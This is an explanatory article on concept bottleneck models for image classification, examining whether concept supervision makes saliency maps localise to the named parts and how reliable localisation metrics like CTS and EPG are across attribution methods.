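# Concept bottleneck models and the localisation of saliency in neural networks

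## What are concept bottleneck models and saliency maps, and why might one sharpen the other?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that works in two steps. It first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", from an input, usually an image. It then predicts the label, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis, from those concept predictions alone. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to label through thousands of internal numbers that have no names, so it is hard to tell why it chose a label. The usual aid is a saliency map, an overlay on the image that shows how much each part contributed to an output.

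The hope is that a network with a separate output for "red wing" will base that output on the wing, so that a saliency map for it will mark the wing and little else. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the desirable properties of a concept. It also matters in practice. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist who finds "fracture" among a model's predicted concepts and assumes that the model used the same features of the X-ray as she did. If it did not, she may miss something or give weight to something irrelevant.

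### Two functions in a row

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and form, though simpler versions for faces and animals date from 2009. They write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The concept predictor g turns the image x into k concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into the label. The scores are called a "bottleneck" because f receives information about the image only through them. Converting an existing network into a concept bottleneck model only requires resizing one layer to k units and adding a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) that ties each unit to one concept.

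Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, g takes a knee X-ray and predicts ten graded concepts, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs at particular places on the bone, and f uses these to predict a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. In the second, g predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird in a photograph, and f uses them to classify it as one of 200 species. Both models allow an intervention, in which a user overwrites a predicted concept and f recomputes the label. This isn't possible in a standard network trained only on the label, because it has no predicted concepts to overwrite. For example, a radiologist who recognises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct that value and get a new grade.

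### Three ways to train it

L is the loss on the label, and C is the loss on the concepts, summed over all k of them. The true label is y and the true concepts are c. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes with a standard network of the same shape. The last column gives the error rates they reported in 2020 for the bird task.

| Training | Concept predictor g | Label predictor f | Species error |
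|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises C(g(x), c) | minimises L(f(c), y), on true concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | minimises C(g(x), c), then stays fixed | minimises L(f(g(x)), y), on predicted concepts | 24.3% |
| Joint | minimises L(f(g(x)), y) + λ C(g(x), c), together with f | same objective | 19.9% |
| Standard | minimises L(f(g(x)), y), together with f | same objective | 17.5% |

Independent training fits f to true concepts, but f then has to work with predicted ones. Sequential training removes this mismatch by fitting g first and then training f on its outputs. In joint training, errors on the label also change g, and the constant λ sets how strongly the concept labels constrain the concept scores. The joint model becomes a standard network as λ shrinks to zero and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the X-rays and 0.01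 for the birds.

For saliency, the important difference is between joint training and the other two methods, because only in joint training can the label affect which pixels a concept score depends on. Independent and sequential training use the same g, so they have the same concept maps and can differ only in f.

Some later papers misstate the schemes. Furby and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, describe sequential training as fitting f first and then g, which cannot work because f needs the outputs of g as its inputs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes independent training as fitting the label predictor on the network's original features, which would leave no bottleneck. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) keeps the original order.

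### The bird photographs and their two kinds of label

Much of the evidence about CBMs and saliency comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds marked which of 312 attributes applied and how certain they were, from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). CUB also marks the positions of 15 body parts, each with a single point and a flag showing whether the part is visible. It has no outlines or boxes around the parts.

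The attribute marks are noisy. One worker might mark a belly as red where another chose "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are marked as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that mark. They then dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species after the vote, which left the 112 that most later work uses. These labels are class-level, meaning that every photograph of a species has the same concepts, whatever the photograph shows. The knee X-rays have instance-level labels, which are assigned to each image separately.

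Class-level labels do no harm when the class determines which concepts appear in the image. Furby and colleagues (2024) give an example with playing cards. If the class is "two of hearts", the concepts "two" and "hearts" are right for every image in it. But many different triplets of cards count as a "straight flush", so only instance-level labels can record which cards an image shows. Bird species fall between these cases. A mallard drake and a mallard hen share one list of concepts although they look quite different, and a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch is still labelled with a leg colour.

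Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that class-level and instance-level labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only 84% of those where the crowdworker was most certain. Some of the disagreement must come from crowdworkers' mistakes, so 82% probably understates how well the class-level labels match what a careful observer would see. The rest comes from hidden parts and plumage differences within a species, and in those cases the class-level label is wrong for that image.

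High concept accuracy, the usual evidence that a CBM has learned its concepts, is therefore compatible with any saliency map on CUB. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues match the class-level labels about 97% of the time, far more often than the people who annotated the individual photographs do. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a network which recognises the species could score 100% by looking up that species' concepts in a table, without evidence from the wing, the bill or the legs.

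### What a saliency map computes

A saliency method takes a trained network, one image and one output score, and assigns each pixel or region a number called its attribution. The score can be for a label or a concept. Work on CBMs often uses four such methods.

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear score, S = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, with the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ as its weights. The map shows the absolute values of these derivatives, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

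Gradients fail where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised F. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, typically a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies it by the change in the pixel:

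IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between this image's score and a blank image's score, so the map shows each pixel's share of that difference. In the example, x has an attribution of 1, which is the full difference.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begins with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A unit k with relevance Rₖ divides it among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

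Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where a is a unit's activation and w the weight of a connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance on a pixel means evidence for the presence of the thing in question, and negative relevance means evidence against it. The rule has several variants. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, preferred LRP for CBMs because it tends to gather relevance on whole features, where Integrated Gradients produces a fine-grained, pixel-by-pixel map.

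Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer, whose units still form a grid over the image. They use these averages as weights to sum the feature maps, then set negative values to zero. The result is a blurry map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, of the regions that raise the score. The method works with any differentiable output, so it can map a concept such as "red wing" as well as a class such as "cardinal".

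### A label map is a weighted sum of concept maps

Margeloiu and colleagues separate two sorts of map in a CBM: maps of g, from pixels to a concept, and maps of f, from concepts to the label. Putting f and g together gives a map from pixels to the label, the only one of the three that a standard network also has. The chain rule of calculus connects them:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂cⱼ) · (∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The first factor is a single number, the sensitivity of the label score to concept j. The second, taken over all pixels i, is the gradient map of that concept. The gradient map for the label is therefore the sum of the concept maps, each weighted by the label score's sensitivity to that concept. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, f is a single linear layer, so these weights depend on the species but not on the image.

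Much the same holds for the other methods, with some qualifications. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) splits Integrated Gradients into the portions that flow through each unit of a hidden layer and shows that the portions add up to the whole; the concept layer can serve as that hidden layer. If f is linear, each portion is the concept's own map times its weight. In LRP, the relevance that reaches the pixels is also a sum over the concepts it passed through. For Grad-CAM the sum is exact until the step that removes negative values, and for plain gradients until one takes absolute values. Some recent systems are designed around this relation. *SL-CBM* (2026), for example, builds its class map as a linear combination of concept maps, with the classifier's weights as coefficients.

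A sum conceals its terms, and a toy model makes the danger plain. Take an image of three pixels: wing, head and background. There are two concepts, "red wing" and "hooked bill", and the label score is their sum, y = c₁ + c₂. In model A each concept reads its own part. In model B "red wing" is head plus background, and "hooked bill" is wing minus background. The gradient maps are:

| Map | Wing | Head | Background |
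|---|---|---|---|
| A, "red wing" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, "hooked bill" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, "red wing" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, "hooked bill" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B, label | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label maps are identical and look ideal, with all the weight on the bird and none on the background. But in B, both concepts depend on the wrong part of the bird. Both also depend on the background, with opposite signs that cancel in the label map.

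Training may not reveal model B's error. Suppose every training image is either (1, 1, 0), a red-winged bird with a hooked bill, or (0, 0, 0), a bird with neither. Both models then predict every concept correctly. On a new image (1, 0, 0), a red-winged bird with a straight bill, model A correctly gives the concepts (1, 0), but model B gives (0, 1), getting both wrong. Both models give a label score of 1.

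The toy model also shows that the choice of saliency method matters. On the training image (1, 1, 0), Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives B's "red wing" the map (0, 1, 0). The background pixel gets no credit because it is as dark as the baseline, even though brightening it would change the concept's output.

Real models have far more room for this. With k concepts and a single label score, one can alter the concept maps in k − 1 independent directions at every pixel without changing the label map, or 111 directions for CUB. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of standard networks in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, which is that their maps combine the contributions of all internal features. The paper's map for a northern flicker, a woodpecker, marks the head but does not show whether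 the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe determined the prediction.

If a CBM's species label depends on wing, bill, tail and leg concepts together, the label map will cover most of the bird even when every concept depends on exactly the right part. A diffuse label map is then correct, and isn't evidence that the concepts are poorly localised. The claim that concept supervision sharpens saliency therefore has to be tested on the concept maps.

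### Why concept labels might localise attributions, and why they might not

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) might sharpen saliency maps because of how they are trained. A standard network learns only from each image's species label, so it can use any feature that separates the species. A CBM is corrected separately on each named attribute, such as "red wing". A stripe on the head may identify one species perfectly but predict "red wing" poorly if other red-winged species have plain heads. All of these species share the red wing itself, so a network trained to predict the concept across them should end up using it.

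An experiment by Koh and colleagues fits this reasoning. They cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, pairing each species with one type of scene in training and reshuffling the pairs at test time. The standard network's species error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. They attribute the difference to each concept occurring in several species, and so against several types of background, which weakens the link between concept and background. They add that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the kind of shift. The experiment also only tests whether a model relies on the bird or the background, and a concept predictor that ignores the background can still use the head to predict wing concepts.

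Concept bottlenecks may not sharpen saliency maps, however, because concept labels record whether a concept is present, but not where. The concept predictor g affects the concept loss only through its outputs on the training images, so two predictors with the same outputs on those images get the same loss, even if one uses the wing and the other the head. Furby and colleagues (2024) likewise note that a CBM has no ground truth for which input features to use and has to discover them. The architecture usually doesn't help either, because in common image networks each concept score can depend on most or all of the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) therefore uses concept and class labels to fix what the scores mean and predict, and separate region labels to guide the evidence behind them.

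Class-level labels weaken the favourable argument further. Under the majority vote, all 112 concept labels follow from the species, so they give no information about an individual photograph beyond its species. They do provide 112 ways to sort the 200 species into two groups, which may still favour features that related species share, such as a red wing. But a network that can tell the species apart by their heads can reproduce every grouping from the head alone.

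## How is localisation measured, and can the measurement be trusted?

A localisation score compares a concept's attribution map with an annotation of where the concept is in the image. Researchers have applied at least six such scores to CBMs. Some use only the highest point of the map and others use all of it, so two scores can give conflicting results for the same map. Both kinds of score also depend on the attribution method that produced the map, and changing the method can more than double a score.

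### Scores that use only the peak

The simplest score is the pointing game. A map counts as a hit if its highest point lies inside the annotated region, and the model's score is its share of hits. This requires an outline or a box around each part. CUB marks each bird part with only a single point, called a keypoint, so researchers using it have adapted the game in several ways.

Furby and colleagues (2023) measured the average distance in pixels between the peak and the keypoint across images. This distance pointing game needs no cut-off for a hit, but a distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. With LRP, their CBM's peaks were on average around 100 pixels from the keypoint, in images of 299 by 299 pixels. A peak placed at random in such an image lies on average 114 pixels from the centre, and further from any other point, so 100 pixels is weak evidence of localisation.

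PCK, short for "percentage of correct keypoints", again uses a distance cut-off. Saralajew and colleagues count a peak as correct if its distance from the keypoint is at most 0.15 times the diagonal of the box around the bird. They include only images where the concept is present, the model predicts it and the keypoint is visible, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. If the box is square and the keypoint is well away from its edges, a random peak inside the box would be correct about 14% of the time. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) uses a network that divides the image into patches and gives each patch a weight. Ramachandram counts a hit when the patch with the highest weight is at most one patch away from the keypoint.

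Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS). They crop each photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all birds are about equally large. They then compute a map for the concept, usually with a variant of Grad-CAM called Grad-CAM++, and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its peak. The concept passes on that image if the annotated part lies entirely inside the box. With C concepts, Iᶜ for the images that contain concept c, R for the annotated region and B for the box, the score is

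CTS = (1/C) · Σ_c (1/|Iᶜ|) · Σ_{x in Iᶜ} 1[R_c(x) ⊆ B_c(x)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each concept counts equally, however many images contain it.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* uses a looser rule under the same name. The box only has to touch the annotated region, so a peak on the chin can count as a hit for the lips. The paper therefore describes its CTS as an upper bound on how often the peak falls inside the region. Scores for similar models differ widely between the two versions. On CUB, Huang and colleagues report 11.7% to 26.2% for the original CBM, depending on the underlying network, while *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reports 53.1% for a joint CBM and 56.2% for a sequential one. The papers also use different networks and versions of Grad-CAM, so the looser rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader can't compare CTS values across papers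 without checking which rule each paper uses.

### Scores that use the whole map

The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) measures how much of the attribution falls in the right place. It is the main localisation score of Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for CBMs. If A(p) is the attribution at pixel p, and M(p) is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside, then

EPG = Σₚ M(p) · max(A(p), 0) / Σₚ max(A(p), 0).

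EPG is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the region. It requires a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the region, and it ignores negative attribution.

Furby and colleagues used a related measure, the proportion of relevance, in their 2024 experiments on images of three playing cards. They divided the relevance on the card that the concept names by the relevance on all three cards. Relevance on the background doesn't count, so relevance spread evenly over three cards of equal size scores one third, not the card's share of the image. They also computed the proportion separately for positive and negative relevance. A well-localised map has a high proportion of the positive relevance and a low proportion of the negative relevance on the named card.

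A peak score and a whole-map score can disagree. The grid below, for example, is an attribution map for "red wing", and the wing occupies the four bold cells.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **4** | **1** | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | **−3** | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The highest value, 4, is on the wing, so the pointing game records a hit. The positive values add up to 20, and those on the wing add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. EPG is therefore 6/20 = 0.30, and 70% of the positive attribution lies outside the wing. The −3 on the wing does not affect either score.

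The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose each wing cell has the value 4, one background cell has 5 and the rest have 0. The pointing game records a miss because the peak is in the background, although EPG is 16/21, or 0.76. A single noisy pixel can determine a peak score. EPG is more stable, but weak saliency spread over a large background can lower it even when the wing is clearly the brightest area.

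### What an uninformative map would score

A map with the same value everywhere has an EPG equal to the region's share of the image. In the grid above, the wing covers a quarter of the cells, so a uniform map would score 0.25, and the actual map's 0.30 is barely better.

An EPG of 0.2 would therefore be poor for a part that fills a fifth of the image but very good for an eye. In the Pascal-Part dataset, which has outlines for parts of people, animals and vehicles, a torso covers 16.28% of the image on average and a left eyebrow covers 0.09%. A uniform map would score about 180 times as high on the torso as on the eyebrow.

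Peak scores have the same problem, and it affects the two versions of CTS in opposite directions. The table gives the score of an uninformative map on a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, for a square part well away from the edges.

| Score | Part covers 1% of the image | Part covers 10% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| EPG, uniform map | 1% | 10% |
| Pointing game, random peak | 1% | 10% |
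| CTS, part must fit inside the box | 9% | 0.7% |
| CTS, box must touch the part | 25% | 52% |

The original rule requires the whole part to fit into a 90-pixel box, so large parts are hard to hit and a part wider than the box can never pass. The looser rule makes large parts easy to hit. Raw scores under either rule therefore can't show that a model localises heads better than eyes.

For a single keypoint the two rules are the same, and a random peak would pass about 16% of the time on an image of this size. The lowest scores that Huang and colleagues report for the original CBM, 11.7% to 13.7%, are from three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. If those networks had the usual 224-pixel input, they did no better than random peaks. The score alone doesn't show whether the networks base their concepts on the wrong places or Grad-CAM++, a method designed for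 convolutional networks, produces poor maps for transformers.

### Hiding the part instead

A behavioural test measures how far a concept score falls when part of the image is hidden, so it needs no attribution map. If the score for "grey forehead" depends on the forehead, hiding the head should lower it a lot. Huang and colleagues found that their CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% on one photograph, and 82.7% after they removed the head. The Grad-CAM map for the same concept was brightest on the underside of the bird, so the map and the test both suggested that the score depended little on the forehead. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al., 2025) turns this kind of test into three locality metrics.

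The usual objection to masking tests is that masked images are unlike the training data. A network that has never seen a bird with a black or blurred rectangle for a head may respond to the rectangle itself, for instance because its edges resemble some other feature. The score can then change for reasons unrelated to the missing part. Alshami and colleagues avoid masking tests of locality for this reason.

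A partial answer is to hide other areas as well and compare. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names, then an unrelated part, then a random area. They tested a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector, and a CBM of their own that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image. The average falls in the concept score, some of which follow by subtraction from the differences they report, were:

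| Model | Named part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random area blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-patch CBM (scores from −1 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| CEM (scores from 0 to 1) | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 |

Blurring an unrelated part (second column) affects the small-patch CBM about two thirds as much as blurring the named part (first column), so the first column alone would overstate how much the model depends on the named part. For CEM, which part is blurred makes almost no difference. Because the score scales differ, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

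A random area is a weak control because it may fall on plain background, where blurring changes little. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* instead uses other annotated parts of the same object that are close in size to the target, and shifted copies of the target's mask that stay at least 95% inside the object. Blurring these areas disturbs the image about as much as blurring the target does.

Controls don't solve the problem of redundant evidence. Suppose a predictor takes the larger of two signals, one from the wing and one from the head. If the head's signal is at least as large, hiding the wing leaves the score unchanged, even though the predictor would have used the wing if the head had been hidden. A small drop in the score therefore shows that the hidden part wasn't necessary for the score on that image, but not that the network can't use it.

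Furby and colleagues suggested in 2023 that future work use Remove and Retrain, in which researchers delete pixels from the training images too and train a new network on them, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar. However, this tests a different network, which may have learned other cues. If red wings always occur with striped heads, a network trained on images with the wings deleted can learn to predict "red wing" from the stripes. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the original network had used the wing.

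Changing the part instead of hiding it is another way to avoid the objection. Alshami and colleagues used SUB, a benchmark of synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. Six CBMs trained on CUB recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, and correctly marked the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. This is strong evidence that the concept scores don't follow the visible attribute closely, although synthetic birds may differ from photographs in ways that affect the models.

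### One model, three attribution methods

If a map's peak or mass is in the wrong place, the model may be using the wrong evidence, or the attribution method may be misrepresenting the model. Furby and colleagues found in 2023 that the peaks from Integrated Gradients were about a third further from the keypoints than those from LRP or plain gradients. The CBM and the images were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the methods.

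*CBM-Bench* tests this on a larger scale. Alshami and colleagues trained six CBMs, all with a ResNet-50 as the underlying network and three times each from different random starting points:

- the original CBM, which they trained jointly
- CEM
- MCBM, a "minimal" CBM that adds noise to the concept scores during training to limit what they can carry
- AR-CBM, which predicts yes-or-no concepts one after another, each depending on the earlier ones
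- two versions of SCBM, a "stochastic" CBM that models how the concepts vary together

The experiments used CUB and two datasets with part outlines, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has 40 part concepts, such as "quadruped tail" and "car side mirror". The version of Pascal-Part in these experiments has 89 part concepts and contains only images with a single object.

They computed EPG with Grad-CAM, Input×Gradient and Guided Grad-CAM. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. In the table, the first number in each cell is the original CBM's EPG, and the brackets give the range over all six models. The uniform-map column is the average share of the image that the masks cover, calculated from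 the mask sizes that *CBM-Bench* lists for the training images.

| Dataset | Uniform map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | about 0.12 | 0.280 (0.260–0.403) | 0.652 (0.525–0.684) | 0.219 (0.219–0.293) |
| PartImageNet | about 0.07 | 0.112 (0.112–0.174) | 0.197 (0.197–0.230) | 0.114 (0.109–0.123) |
| Pascal-Part | about 0.05 | 0.064 (0.056–0.074) | 0.082 (0.075–0.099) | 0.050 (0.048–0.059) |

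On CUB, the same CBM puts 22%, 28% or 65% of its positive attribution in the right region, depending on the attribution method. Changing the model has a much smaller effect, as the best and worst of the six models differ by at most 16 percentage points under any one method.

The CUB scores also come from a less demanding test than those in the other two rows. *CBM-Bench* gives mask sizes for CUB that are those of whole birds, not of wings or bills, so the score appears to measure how much attribution falls on the bird rather than the background. A model that predicted "red wing" entirely from the head could get a perfect score.

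The choice of method also changes which model looks best. Alshami and colleagues ranked the six models by EPG under each method and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
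| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the nine correlations does, the one between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM is computed partly from Grad-CAM. MCBM's rank on CUB depends on the saliency method. It has the lowest EPG of the six models with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but ties for the highest with Input×Gradient. On Pascal-Part, the models' EPG scores are so close (within 0.011 of each other for Input×Gradient) that their order may be mostly noise.

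These differences also affect other measures that use EPG. Alshami and colleagues define an "intervention risk" for each model that adds three terms, which are a leakage score, 1 − EPG, and 1 minus a score for how distinct the concepts are. For the original CBM on CUB, the 1 − EPG term is 0.72 with Grad-CAM and 0.35 with Guided Grad-CAM.

Coarse resolution partly explains the low scores for small parts. With a 224-pixel input, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. About half of the 89 parts in Pascal-Part are smaller than one cell on average. Even a Grad-CAM map with a single bright cell, exactly over an eyebrow, would put most of its attribution outside the eyebrow. But Input×Gradient gives a value for every pixel, and its scores on Pascal-Part are even lower, so coarse maps can't be the only reason.

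*CBM-Bench* also measures semantic coherence, which needs no outlines. It tests whether a concept's map marks similar-looking things in different images. For each image that contains the concept, Alshami and colleagues average the features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, weighted by the positive attribution. The resulting vector describes what the map marks in that image. Coherence is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. The six models score 46–52% on CUB, 42–45% on PartImageNet, and 34–40% on Pascal-Part.

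A coherent map can still be wrong. If the map for "red wing" always highlighted the head, the vectors would all describe heads and the coherence would be high. A map that always covered the whole bird would also give fairly similar vectors. Alshami and colleagues suggest that their own maps are probably too broad, often covering the whole object or a large area around the part, and that they can be consistently wrong.

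### Maps that barely depend on the model

Guided Grad-CAM has the highest EPG for all six models on all three datasets, but this may not be a good reason to prefer it, because there are doubts about whether it describes the model at all.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests for attribution methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and draws the map again. The second trains a network on data with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method describes what a network has learned, its maps should change in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants hardly changed, and that they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024),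 a review, lists Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed in this way. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks.

This casts doubt on the 0.652 for CUB. Bird photographs often show a sharp bird in front of a blurred background, so an edge detector would put much of its output on the bird regardless of what the CBM had learned. The EPG of an untrained network under the same method would be a better baseline than a uniform map, because it would show how much of the score comes from the photographs.

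*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the weight test depend on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, attribution methods marked the right object and gave maps that looked clearly different from those of a random network, which reverses some of the 2018 findings. The paper still accepts the principle behind the checks, that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* adds that numerical comparisons and visual impressions sometimes disagree about whether a map has changed. A failed sanity check is therefore a reason to distrust a method on the kind of image tested, but it doesn't prove that the method fails on every kind.

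### Accurate maps can still mislead

Even a method that depends on the model may not measure what the reader wants to know. Suppose a concept score depends on the brightness x of one pixel through F(x) = 5x − 4x². The score is 0 for a black pixel and 1 for x = 1, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the pixel an attribution of 1. But the gradient at x = 1 is 5 − 8 = −3, so making the pixel slightly brighter would lower the score. Two methods can therefore disagree when both are correct. Here, Integrated Gradients measures the difference in score between this image and a black one, while the gradient measures the effect of small changes to this image.

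Attribution outside the part also does not always mean that a model uses the wrong evidence. Suppose a colour cast tints a whole photograph. A wing pixel then records c + s, where c is the wing's real redness and s is the cast, and a background pixel records only s. A model that subtracts the background pixel from the wing pixel gets exactly c, whatever the lighting. The background contains no information about the wing's redness, but the model uses it to remove the cast. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

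EPG can penalise this model even when its answer is correct. Let c = 1, and measure pixel values relative to an average, so they can be negative. With s = 0.5, Input×Gradient gives the wing 1.5 and the background −0.5. EPG excludes the negative value, so it is 1. With s = −0.5, the wing and background both get 0.5, and EPG falls to 0.5, although the model and its answer haven't changed. The model breaks locality because its score depends on pixels outside the wing, but it doesn't use a proxy, and it would still recognise a red wing on a bird of a new species.

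A further weakness of Grad-CAM is that it assumes each cell of its coarse grid describes the pixels beneath it. Huang and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed in deep networks. A feature in such a network can draw on most of the image, so a cell above the wing may hold information about the head. If the concept predictor uses that cell, Grad-CAM will mark the wing, and the prediction will count as correctly localised under every localisation score even though it depends on the head. The reverse error is also possible, where a prediction that depends on the wing is scored as a failure because Grad-CAM marks another part.

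Building the map into the model doesn't remove this problem. The model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* averages a value from each cell to get the concept score, so its map shows exactly how much each cell contributed. The map doesn't show which pixels determined a cell's value, and the paper adds a masking objective to training partly for that reason. A score can be traced exactly to the pixels only in a network where each cell's value depends on a small patch of the image.

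### Which conclusions survive a change of method

The clearest result comes from the two datasets with part outlines, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. For every model and method in *CBM-Bench*, on average at least 77% of the positive attribution falls outside the named part on PartImageNet, and at least 90% on Pascal-Part. Yet the original CBM predicts 99% and 96% of the concept labels correctly on these datasets, so high concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that the saliency map will concentrate on the named part.

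The raw scores exaggerate the failure because the parts are small. The models score 1.5 to 3.1 times as high as a uniform map on PartImageNet, and 0.9 to 1.8 times as high on Pascal-Part. On PartImageNet, the maps from all three methods somewhat favour the right part, but on Pascal-Part the Input×Gradient maps show almost no preference for it.

On CUB, less than half of the attribution falls on the bird for every model with Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, but more than half does with Guided Grad-CAM. Most rankings of the models also change with the method. One exception is that CEM has a higher EPG than the original CBM in all nine combinations of dataset and method, although the difference on Pascal-Part is never more than 0.003.

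In the blurring test of Saralajew and colleagues, CEM's concept scores hardly changed when the named part was blurred out. This is compatible with CEM's EPG result on CUB, because EPG on CUB appears to count attribution anywhere on the bird as correct, while the blurring test examines one part. A higher EPG on CUB is therefore not evidence that a model bases "red wing" on the wing.

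## Do concept bottleneck models localise better than standard networks?

On simple images with accurate labels, training on concept labels alone can produce well-localised saliency maps for concepts. Whether those maps are better localised than a standard network's is still unclear, because very few experiments compare the two. The main comparison of concept outputs uses synthetic images of playing cards, and its standard network would have scored close to chance whatever it had learned. The nearest equivalent on real images is a study of melanoma diagnosis, but the researchers also trained the concept model on region labels. Concept bottleneck models did better than standard networks in an experiment that swapped the backgrounds of bird images, but it compared error rates, not saliency maps.

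### Three comparisons that papers run together

The claim that CBMs localise better can mean that a concept output has a more local saliency map than the same unit in a standard network. A researcher can follow Koh and colleagues and give both networks identical layers, so that the standard network has k unnamed units where the CBM has its k concepts. The networks then differ only in the concept loss. However, nothing in the standard network ties a particular unit to red wings, so it isn't an error if that unit's map misses the wing.

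The claim can also be about the label. Both networks have an output for "cardinal", so this comparison is fair, and it matters most to someone choosing between them. But it shows little about the concepts, because a CBM's label map adds up its concept maps, and the sum can look ideal even when every concept depends on the wrong part.

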